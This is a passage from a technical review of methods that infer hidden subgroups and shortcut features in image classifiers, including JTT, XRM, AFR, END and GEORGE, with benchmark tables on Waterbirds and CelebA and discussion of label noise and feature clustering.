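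$T$ has to be tuned for each dataset. The best values for JTT ranged from 1 epoch on CelebA to 60 on Waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues found them using validation data with group labels.

### Tuning with and without group annotations

Liu and colleagues tested how much three of the methods depend on those annotations by tuning each one twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

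| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three do worse than the ordinary model in the same paper, which gets 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tuned the ordinary model for worst-group accuracy. But Pezeshki and colleagues trained an ordinary model without any group annotations and still got 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA. Without annotations to tune it, JTT seems to do worse than ordinary training. In the results they list, it averages 58.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training.

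This is probably because using the shortcut raises average accuracy. JTT's best settings lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by four points, so anyone choosing settings by average accuracy will reject them. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties on large weights and more training epochs, both of which make memorisation easier.

Fairly few annotations are enough for tuning. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning with smaller annotated validation sets and measured JTT's worst-group accuracy.

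| Validation examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, 119 annotated images worked as well as the full set, but performance dropped at about 60. Even if four groups shared 60 images equally, one error would change a group's accuracy by almost seven points, which is too coarse for choosing between similar settings. CelebA's validation set is much larger, so one twentieth of it still contains 993 images.

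Qiu and colleagues' automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which weights held-out examples by how badly a fully trained model predicts them, needed even fewer annotations. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly all of its improvement with five annotated validation images. With the same five images, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on data balanced across annotated groups, overfitted and did worse than ordinary training. DFR trained on the annotations, while AFR used them only to choose settings, so DFR gained more as annotations became plentiful and overtook AFR on CelebA.

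Needing five annotations instead of thousands reduces the work, but someone still has to know what to annotate. A person who labels image backgrounds, for example, must already suspect that backgrounds matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and Pezeshki and colleagues argue that it defeats the purpose of discovering groups. The objection is weaker for a developer who knows the shortcut and only wants to avoid labelling a large training set. It seems decisive when the goal is to find an unknown group, and several later methods try to address it by removing the stopping epoch or choosing it without group labels.

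### Clustering early outputs

Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, also relies on the early model, but it uses more than whether each prediction is right. It clusters the model's outputs in the first few epochs, then trains with a sampler that picks examples from small clusters more often.

Their formulas for early training, above, show why outputs can reveal more than errors do. The next table applies the formulas to the Waterbirds counts, again assuming that bird and background are equally strong signals. A positive number means a push towards the correct label.

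| Group | Push from the bird | Push from the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,682 | 3,442 | 7,124 |
| Landbirds on water | 3,682 | −873 | 2,809 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,113 | 873 | 1,986 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1,113 | −3,442 | −2,329 |

Only waterbirds on land have a negative total, so in this idealised case an error set would contain only them. Landbirds on water are classified correctly, but their total is less than half that of landbirds on land. A method that compares outputs within the landbird class can therefore separate two groups that JTT does not. Yang and colleagues proved that nearly all examples separate this way early in training, provided the majority group outnumbers the minority by a large enough margin relative to the noise in the features.

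On Colored MNIST, a small network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. Clustering the outputs separated the minority from the majority, and minority groups of different colours from each other. JTT would put all these minority groups into a single error set.

SPARE can run without group-annotated validation data. Yang and colleagues had no such data for tuning on Restricted ImageNet, where they report accuracy on minority groups up to 23.2% higher than that of rival methods. Their largest gain in worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret, since the abstract gives 21.1% and the introduction gives 42.9%. SPARE still needs a suitable early epoch, although the theory limits the search to the first few.

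### Judging examples the model has not seen

AFR has no $T$ to choose, because a fully trained model still does badly on minority examples it has not seen. It does have the setting $\gamma$, which controls how strongly poor predictions count. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR beat ordinary training on Waterbirds for every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 30 and was close to its best by 6. They explain this with the effective sample size:

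$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and the weights sum to 1. If 100 examples share the weight equally, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 100. As $\gamma$ rises, $N_{\text{eff}}$ drops sharply and then levels off, because the weight has settled on a set of badly predicted images that hardly changes as $\gamma$ increases further. This insensitivity to $\gamma$ probably also explains why five annotated images were enough to tune AFR, since five images give little information about four groups, but most settings work anyway.

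Part of the gain on Waterbirds comes from balancing the two labels and has little to do with finding a minority. At $\gamma = 0$, the method only balances the labels and does not use the first model's predictions. Worst-group accuracy still rose considerably, because waterbirds on land belong to the rarer class.

AFR's results on chest X-rays are less encouraging. The task was to detect pneumonia in images from two collections, and the shortcut was which collection an image came from. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 95.3% but only 4.4% on the worst group. AFR raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0% but lowered the average to 70.1%, and JTT raised it to 52.3% but lowered the average to 64.2%. DFR, which uses group annotations, did little better on the worst group (59.8%). These worst-group accuracies are only slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so none of these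 models would be much use in a hospital.

### Two models that mislead each other

AFR still uses annotated validation data to choose its settings. The method of Pezeshki and colleagues, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), does not. It also uses held-out predictions, but it deliberately makes the models worse:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each half.
2. During training, have each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on.
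3. Where it confidently disagrees with the recorded label, replace that label with its prediction, with a probability that grows with its confidence. The other network then trains on the changed label.
4. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels.
5. Mark every example whose original label at least one of the two networks gets wrong.

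The marked and unmarked examples form two environments. Crossing them with the class labels gives the groups for group DRO. The probability in step 3 is

$$P(\text{change}) = \left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to its preferred label. With two classes this is $2p - 1$. Suppose a network that has never seen a certain waterbird on land calls it a landbird with probability 0.9. The label then changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8, and the other network learns from this image that land means landbird. Pezeshki and colleagues call the effect an echo chamber.

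The ideal network for XRM gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Making the networks worse helps because an ordinary model gets too many minority examples right. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gets about 62% of the worst group right, so grouping examples by its errors would put more than half of that group with the majority. Removing either the held-out predictions or the label changes made the results worse.

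With XRM's groups, group DRO reached 88.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 72.1% on MultiNLI and 72.2% on CivilComments, averaged over ten runs. With human annotations it reached 86.5%, 88.3%, 73.4% and 73.8%. The averages across the four datasets were 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human annotations. Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no group annotations. Most of the planes it marked were not against blue skies, and most of the deer were not on green landscapes. This test is closer to real discovery than any of the benchmark scores, but the paper shows only a random selection of images and does not measure precision or recall.

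XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with coloured digits, varying whether colour or shape defined the label. In the test data, the other feature usually indicated the wrong label.

| How often each feature matches the label in training | Feature that defines the label | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | A model using only the defining feature |
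|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

No algorithm could tell apart the training data in the first two rows, or in the last two. Yet XRM is right when shape defines the label and badly wrong when colour does, while ordinary training does the opposite. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the data doesn't show which feature should define the label. Someone has to judge whether the easy feature is legitimate. That is simple for backgrounds behind birds, but judging an unfamiliar pattern in an X-ray may take a radiologist.

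### Blurring the input

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes inferring the groups from a fully trained model's predictions on its own training images. The method assumes that a network classifies majority images by one shared rule and memorises the exceptions individually, and that memorised predictions change more easily. The test blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. It takes two predictions per image and requires no choice of stopping epoch or threshold, but it does require a blur strength, which Kumar set so that the blur spans about a tenth of the image's width.

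On Waterbirds, the blur test flagged 462 images, including 169 from the two minority groups, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. The table compares it with JTT's error set. The blur test's counts are Kumar's rates multiplied by the group sizes, so they may be off by an image or so.

| Group | Flagged by the blur test | Share of the group flagged | Share of the group in JTT's error set |
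|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 39 | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 130 | 70.7% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 37 | 3.5% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 255 | 7.3% | 0.1% |

The blur test finds almost twice as many landbirds on water as JTT does, but it misses more waterbirds on land than JTT. Precision within each class also matters, because Kumar splits each class separately. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, and about a third of the flagged landbirds are on water.

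Retraining with the four resulting groups given equal weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed, did not try other blur strengths, and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions, so the method is promising but not yet established. Blur also suits this particular shortcut because it preserves colour and coarse structure, so a lake stays recognisable while the shape of a beak disappears. Blur would probably also remove a thin chest drain, and then the predictions that change might be the ones that relied on the shortcut.

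### Mislabelled examples look like minority examples

These methods all treat disagreement between the model and the recorded label as a sign of a minority example, but a wrong label produces the same disagreement. If an annotator labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a model that relies on the background will classify it as a landbird and have a high loss, as it would for a real waterbird on land. Pezeshki and colleagues note that an earlier method for handling wrong labels uses a very similar signal to theirs, treating confident mistakes on held-out examples as evidence that the label is wrong.

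Wrong labels can easily outnumber a small minority group. Suppose that a tenth of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random and the first model uses only the background. Its error set then contains about 456 mislabelled majority images and 216 correctly labelled minority images, so about two thirds of the set is mislabelled. If 30% of the labels are wrong, that share rises to 89%. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) cites an estimate that up to 40% of labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong.

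They flipped labels at random in two benchmarks and measured worst-group accuracy. They compared methods including Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses a small set of group annotations in training, and their own fix, entropy-based debiasing (END).

| Dataset and method | Clean labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
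| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
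| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Wrong labels barely affect ordinary training but severely degrade JTT. With 20% of labels wrong, even JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds is only 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the second model has learned to give the wrong answer. This can happen because JTT repeats the images in the error set. In the idealised case where the first model uses only the background, that set includes about 911 mislabelled majority images. Repeated 100 times, they outnumber the correctly labelled majority images by 25 to 1.

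END looks for examples on which the model is unsure, using the entropy of its predictions:

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$. The formula does not use the recorded label. If someone has mislabelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, and the model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.06. For a real waterbird on land, the bird and background conflict, so the model might give "landbird" a probability of 0.6, which makes the loss 0.9 and the entropy 0.67. Ranking by loss therefore puts the mislabelled image above the real minority image, and ranking by entropy reverses that order.

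For a simple linear model, Oh and colleagues proved that high-entropy examples tend to lack the shortcut and are no more likely than average to be mislabeled. High-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabeled.

Entropy identifies minority examples only if the model's predictions for them are uncertain. If a network confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the prediction has low entropy and END misses the example. Oh and colleagues therefore replace the first model's usual loss with one proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded label, so that examples whose labels get a low probability have little influence. They also penalise overconfidence and average the predictions of several snapshots of the network, taken while random noise perturbs its training. The second model then trains normally on data in which the high-entropy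 examples appear several times.

When 30% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, up to 30% of the examples END selected were from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data. SSA did better than END on Waterbirds at 10% noise (87.2% against 84.2%), although Oh and colleagues say END consistently beat the other methods whenever labels were noisy. On clean labels, END did slightly worse than JTT on Waterbirds, so its advantage depends on how many labels are wrong, which developers may not know.

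Random flips are artificial, so Oh and colleagues also used two sets of laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where differences between experiments create real noise. They grouped the data by drug and by protein. On one of the two sets, repeating the highest-loss examples raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.860 to 1.196, while END lowered it to 0.785. END's improvement is small compared with the variation between runs, but the experiment shows that emphasizing high-loss examples can raise the worst group's error even without artificial noise.

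*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead estimates how each training example affects performance on a small, carefully checked set with group labels. Mislabelled examples hurt that performance, so the method gives them almost no weight. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in the reweighted data were corrupted. The paper concludes that a limited annotation budget should go mostly into the quality of the checked set. This makes sense when the groups are known, but the method requires the group labels that discovery methods try to avoid.

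Like class labels, group labels can be wrong, and inferred groups always contain some mistakes. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters on coloured digits, using groups inferred by EIIL. These groups matched the true ones for over 95% of examples. With them, Group DRO reached an average test accuracy of 68.2%, and the paper's own method, SCER, reached 72.6%. SCER penalises a classifier for relying on differences between environments within a class. Accuracy varied between runs by 7.0 points for Group DRO and 5.5 points for SCER, so the difference could be due to chance.

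### Retraining without group labels in 2026

Published comparisons often mix methods that use very different amounts of annotation. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) separate them clearly in *SAGE*. Their method clusters image features, trains an image generator on the clusters, and adds synthetic images of the rare clusters. It also generates a balanced set for retraining the last layer, instead of using the annotated data that DFR needs.

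The table below combines their figures with those from three other papers and includes several methods not yet discussed. BAM amplifies the first model's bias before identifying its errors. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained model relies on most, then trains the model further. DISC looks for visual concepts whose link to the label is unstable. CnC contrasts examples that have the same label but different predictions, and DaC recombines parts of different images.

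| Method | Group annotations used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| JTT | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| BAM | None | 89.1% | 80.1% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | Luo and colleagues |
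| DISC | None | 88.7% | not reported | Luo and colleagues |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | Luo and colleagues |
| AFR | Validation, for tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | Qiu and colleagues |
| CnC | Validation, for tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| DaC | Validation, for tuning | 92.3% | 81.9% | Luo and colleagues |
| DFR | Validation, for training the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | Luo and colleagues |
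| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | Luo and colleagues |
| SCER | Training | 91.2% | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |

On these two benchmarks, the best methods that don't use annotations now come close to group DRO. Luo and colleagues say that SAGE outperforms all earlier methods of this kind, but their comparison leaves out XRM, whose published result on CelebA is 3.4 points higher than SAGE's.

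Small differences in scores between papers are weak evidence that one method is better, because even the score reported for group DRO, the reference method, varies. Liu and colleagues report its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.4%, Luo and colleagues as 89.9%, Pezeshki and colleagues as 86.5% and Park and colleagues as 78.6%. A method that scores 88% could therefore be well ahead of group DRO or slightly behind it, depending on which paper's figure is used.

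High accuracy after retraining also doesn't show that a method has identified the groups. Luo and colleagues describe SAGE's clusters as stand-ins for the groups that matter, and note that some of the small clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead of a shortcut.

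## Clustering the network's own features

Predictions and labels alone could not separate blond men from blond women on CelebA, but a network computes much more about an image than its prediction. Its penultimate-layer features are the vector, often of about two thousand numbers, that it passes to the final classifying layer. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water occupy different parts of this feature space, a clustering algorithm might separate them without group annotations.

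*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) cites an early success. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the features of a chest X-ray network and found a large cluster of images of collapsed lungs with chest drains. Sohoni and colleagues developed this idea into GEORGE, which clusters the features and then retrains the model on the clusters.

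### How GEORGE works

1. Train a network with ordinary training and compute the penultimate-layer features of every training example.
2. Reduce the features to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Within each class, fit mixtures of 2 to 10 Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, and keep the number of clusters with the best silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five pieces. Keep a piece as a separate cluster if its silhouette score is higher than the same points had before the split and it is above a minimum size.
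5. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Assign the validation examples to the same clusters, and keep the version of the network with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster.

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The score needs no group annotations, so GEORGE can use it to choose the number of clusters automatically.

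Step 4, over-clustering, is meant to catch small groups. Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures without this step, and both often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. K-means can miss them because it minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, and a small group contributes little to that total.

Suppose the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 56 on land form two round Gaussian clouds of equal width, and k-means is run with two clusters. Splitting the large cloud in half and grouping the small one with the nearer half gives a lower total squared distance to the cluster centres than isolating the small cloud, unless the clouds' centres are more than about 4.4 standard deviations apart. Clouds that far apart barely overlap, so k-means can fail to separate two groups that a person would see on a plot.

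Using more clusters helps only up to a point. Sohoni and colleagues tested this on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits where the task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and 95% of the eights are missing. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. With too many clusters, group DRO optimizes for the worst of many arbitrary fragments. GEORGE filters clusters by silhouette score, which is meant to discard such fragments while keeping the small clusters that are real.

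### Why a failing group should look different

The argument for clustering features is that the last layer computes its predictions from them alone, so two images with identical features get the same prediction. If two groups in the same class had the same distribution of features, the network would have the same accuracy on both. A group with a higher error rate than the rest of its class must therefore have a different distribution of features, and a larger accuracy gap requires a larger difference.

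Sohoni and colleagues give an example of a class with two equally large groups, where the model is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Sorting the examples by whether the model got them right already partly separates the groups, because 60% of the correctly classified examples come from the first group and 80% of the errors come from the second.

One can state the argument exactly with the total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap at all. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the feature distributions of the two groups and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the model's accuracies on them, then

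$$|a_1 - a_2| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2)$$

because the correctly classified features form a single region, and the accuracies are just the shares of each group that fall inside it.

This is sound, but clustering requires more, because two distributions can differ a lot without forming separate clusters. For example, two equally large groups might have features that follow bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations apart and the decision boundary halfway between them. The model is then right on 84% of one group and 16% of the other, yet the combined distribution has only one peak, so its shape doesn't show where to divide the groups. A rare group would have to be even further away to form its own peak.

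The argument also applies only to data on which the model makes mistakes. A large network that has memorised its training set has no accuracy gap on that set, so the argument no longer implies that the training features differ. They may still differ, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Sohoni and colleagues also proved that GEORGE can work in an idealised setting. Their example has two features and four groups. The sign of the second feature gives the label, while the first is a shortcut whose sign matches the label only in the common groups. In the positive class, the common group is centred on (4, 4) and the rare one on (−4, 2). In the negative class, the common group is centred on (−4, −4) and the rare one on (4, −2).

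As the rare groups become rarer and the clouds tighter, a linear model trained in the ordinary way ends up adding the two features, because that direction best separates the two common groups. The sum is −2 for the rare positive group, so the model misclassifies it. The model's accuracy on the rare groups approaches zero, while group DRO's approaches 100%. The four clouds are far apart, so clustering would recover the groups that group DRO needs.

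The general theorem says that, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\hat f) - \min_{f} R_{\text{worst}}(f) \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{1/n}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss on the worst group, $\hat f$ is the model trained on the estimated groups, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With the true annotations, the excess loss would shrink at the same rate, so in this setting not knowing the groups costs nothing in the rate.

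The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each group must be a distinct Gaussian in feature space, the method must have access to that space, and the algorithm that estimates the Gaussians must be given their number. The loss and the model must also change smoothly, and the model's parameters must be bounded. The theorem uses soft assignments, in which each example counts towards every group in proportion to its estimated probability of belonging there, but Sohoni and colleagues found that hard assignments worked better in practice.

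The hidden constants matter too, because the proof divides the error in the estimated distributions by the smallest group's share of the data. For a group the size of the waterbirds on land, the bound on the group's loss is informative only if that error is below about 0.4%. The theorem is therefore best read as explaining why good clusters are enough, and it gives little reason to expect a real network to produce them.

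### How well the clusters match the groups

To measure how well the clusters recovered the groups, Sohoni and colleagues repeated the clustering with different random seeds. For each group, they took the cluster that best matched the true annotations. The precision and recall below are thresholds that this cluster exceeded in the stated share of runs.

| Dataset | Group | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
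|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, pretrained features | Blond men | 6% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Digits | Eights | 1.2% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Skin lesions | Benign, no coloured patch | 48% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Skin lesions | Benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

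On Waterbirds and CelebA, recall is high and precision low, much as with JTT's error sets. The results are similar because on these two datasets GEORGE clustered what Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component, instead of the UMAP features. The loss component is a single number that measures how far an example's features lie from the decision boundary, and they chose it because it had a better silhouette score. They also skipped over-clustering on these datasets because it produced strange splits in one dimension.

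In a network with two classes, the loss component contains the same information as the predicted probability. Clustering it therefore means sorting the images in each class by how wrong the model is and choosing a cut-off. Sohoni and colleagues similarly describe the procedure as essentially picking the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. They also used a heavily regularised first network, which pushes examples further apart along the loss component. GEORGE's results on the two best-known benchmarks therefore provide little evidence on whether the groups form clusters in a richer feature space.

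GEORGE differs from JTT mainly in where the cut-off falls. At the precision and recall in the table, GEORGE's cluster for waterbirds on land would contain about 270 of the 1,113 waterbirds. JTT's error set contains about 185 waterbirds, of which 26% are on land, so it is slightly purer than GEORGE's cluster. JTT finds only 37% of the landbirds on water, while GEORGE's cluster finds at least 93% of them but also includes many false positives. GEORGE finds more of them because it searches each class for images that are closer to the boundary than the others, even if the network still classifies them correctly.

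The cut-off works poorly on CelebA, as Qiu and colleagues' later result would predict. A cluster with a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.88 would contain more than a third of all the blond people in the training set.

Recovery was much better where GEORGE did use UMAP features. The eights are 1.2% of their class, but in four out of five runs they made up more than half of one cluster, an enrichment of at least 45 within the class. On skin lesions, the recall of 0.59 understates the result, because GEORGE often split the lesions without a patch into several clusters. Merging those clusters gives a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97. However, that group is not rare, since it makes up about half of the benign images.

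### Pretrained features or the model's own

Sohoni and colleagues also tried features from BiT, a network that other researchers had trained on a very large collection of images, and clustered them directly with k-means. On CelebA, the best cluster for blond men would now contain about 1,000 people, at least 93% of them men. Among people who are not blond, the clusters distinguished men from women with about 95% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy after retraining rose from 53.7% with the default features to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true annotations.

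But BiT features did worse on the other three datasets. On the digits, the eights never formed their own cluster. A general-purpose network probably represents whatever stands out in ordinary photographs, and a person's gender stands out more than the shape of a handwritten eight. Features learned on the task contain more information about the distinctions that matter for it, including those that mislead the model.

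A developer without group annotations would therefore need some way to choose between the two kinds of features. The silhouette score is a poor guide, because BiT clusters scored much lower than the default clusters on every dataset, including CelebA, where the BiT clusters were far better. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose using a small annotated validation set, but GEORGE was supposed to remove the need for group annotations.

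### The skin-lesion clusters

The paper's most convincing example of discovery comes from the skin-lesion data, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion, and these images all come from a single repository. The patch makes them easy to classify, because a model can separate them from the malignant images without using the lesion itself.

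In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch, although the researchers had not defined any groups among them. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed histopathology, in which a pathologist examines a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The network had separated lesions that doctors could dismiss by eye from those that needed a biopsy.

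The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones without a patch, and 0.875 for distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones that had needed a biopsy. A hospital that chose its decision threshold from the overall results would therefore expect better performance on the difficult lesions than it would get. Even here, clustering only narrowed down which images to examine, and the researchers identified the group by checking those images' diagnostic records.

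On the digits, 60% of the runs split the sevens into two styles. One small cluster consisted largely of sevens with a bar through the stem, a distinction that no annotation recorded. The model's accuracy on these sevens was below 90%, which was worse than on the eights that the researchers had deliberately made rare.

### Estimating worst-group accuracy from clusters

Clusters could be useful even without retraining, because a developer can measure accuracy on each cluster and use the lowest value to estimate worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true values, both for a network trained in the ordinary way and for the one GEORGE retrained.

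| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Estimate from the worst cluster | True worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| Digits | Ordinary | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Digits | GEORGE | 97.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |

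For ordinary training, the estimates are much closer to the truth than average accuracy is. A developer who saw 76.8% on one cluster of birds and 97.3% overall would know that something was wrong. The estimate is still 13.5 points too high, because the cluster mixes waterbirds on land with easier images. The error is smaller with purer clusters. On CelebA, BiT clusters gave an estimate of 33.9% for the ordinary model, and the true value was 40.3%. The estimate for the digits is too low because the worst cluster holds the barred sevens, which are not a separate group in the annotations.

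Sohoni and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the clusters to estimate how much retraining has improved worst-group accuracy. The estimate is close on CelebA, at 14.1 points against a true gain of 13.4, but far too low on Waterbirds, at 1.5 points against a true gain of 12.9.

### Where the 22 points come from

According to the paper's abstract, GEORGE raises worst-group accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. The default gain on Waterbirds is about 13 points. The difference comes from how the researchers chose a checkpoint, a version of the network saved during training.

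The Waterbirds validation set contains many more minority images than the training set. By default, Sohoni and colleagues gave these images less weight to match the training set's proportions. They saw the larger gain when they removed the weights.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted validation set (default) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 12.9 points |
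| Unweighted validation set | 60.7% | 83.3% | 22.6 points |
| True worst-group validation accuracy | 68.8% | 83.8% | 15.0 points |

In the first two rows, Sohoni and colleagues chose the ordinary model by average accuracy and GEORGE's by accuracy on the worst cluster. Removing the weights made worst-cluster accuracy a better guide for choosing GEORGE's model and happened to make the ordinary model slightly worse. Validation data often do have different proportions from training data, as they argue, but the balance in Waterbirds exists only because the dataset's creators knew the groups. A developer who sets aside part of a skewed dataset should expect something closer to 13 points, and perhaps less, since Sohoni and colleagues also took GEORGE's group DRO settings for Waterbirds and CelebA from Sagawa and colleagues, who had the true annotations.

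The paper also reports a 22% average reduction in worst-group error across the four datasets, which is a different measure from the 22 points in the abstract. Group DRO with the true annotations reduced this error by 51%.

On CelebA, the default version gained 13.4 points, but this is weak evidence that its clusters were good because, as Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge, it did poorly even compared with group DRO run on the class labels or on random groups. On skin lesions, retraining left the AUC for lesions that had needed a biopsy almost unchanged (0.875 before and 0.876 after) and lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927. Group DRO with the true annotations did no better on those lesions, so they are probably inherently hard to classify and not merely neglected in training. GEORGE was still useful here because it found the problem.

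Like error-based methods, clustering is vulnerable to wrong labels. A slightly modified GEORGE still outperformed ordinary training on digits and skin lesions as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. The researchers did not test this on Waterbirds because its smallest group is so rare. They note that a cluster of mislabelled images could be useful, because a person can check a few typical members instead of the whole training set.

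### When features keep the structure of subgroups

Long training might also erase the differences between groups. After the training error reaches zero, the features of all examples in a class often shrink towards a single point, a phenomenon called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, clustering the features could not separate the groups within a class.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed that a network's features can still separate subgroups that share a training label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still consisted of two smaller ones. They recovered the original classes by clustering the features, then trained a linear classifier on the recovered labels. It reached 93%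 accuracy on the ten-class test set, about the same as a network trained on the real labels. The smaller clusters were still present after 1,000 epochs of training.

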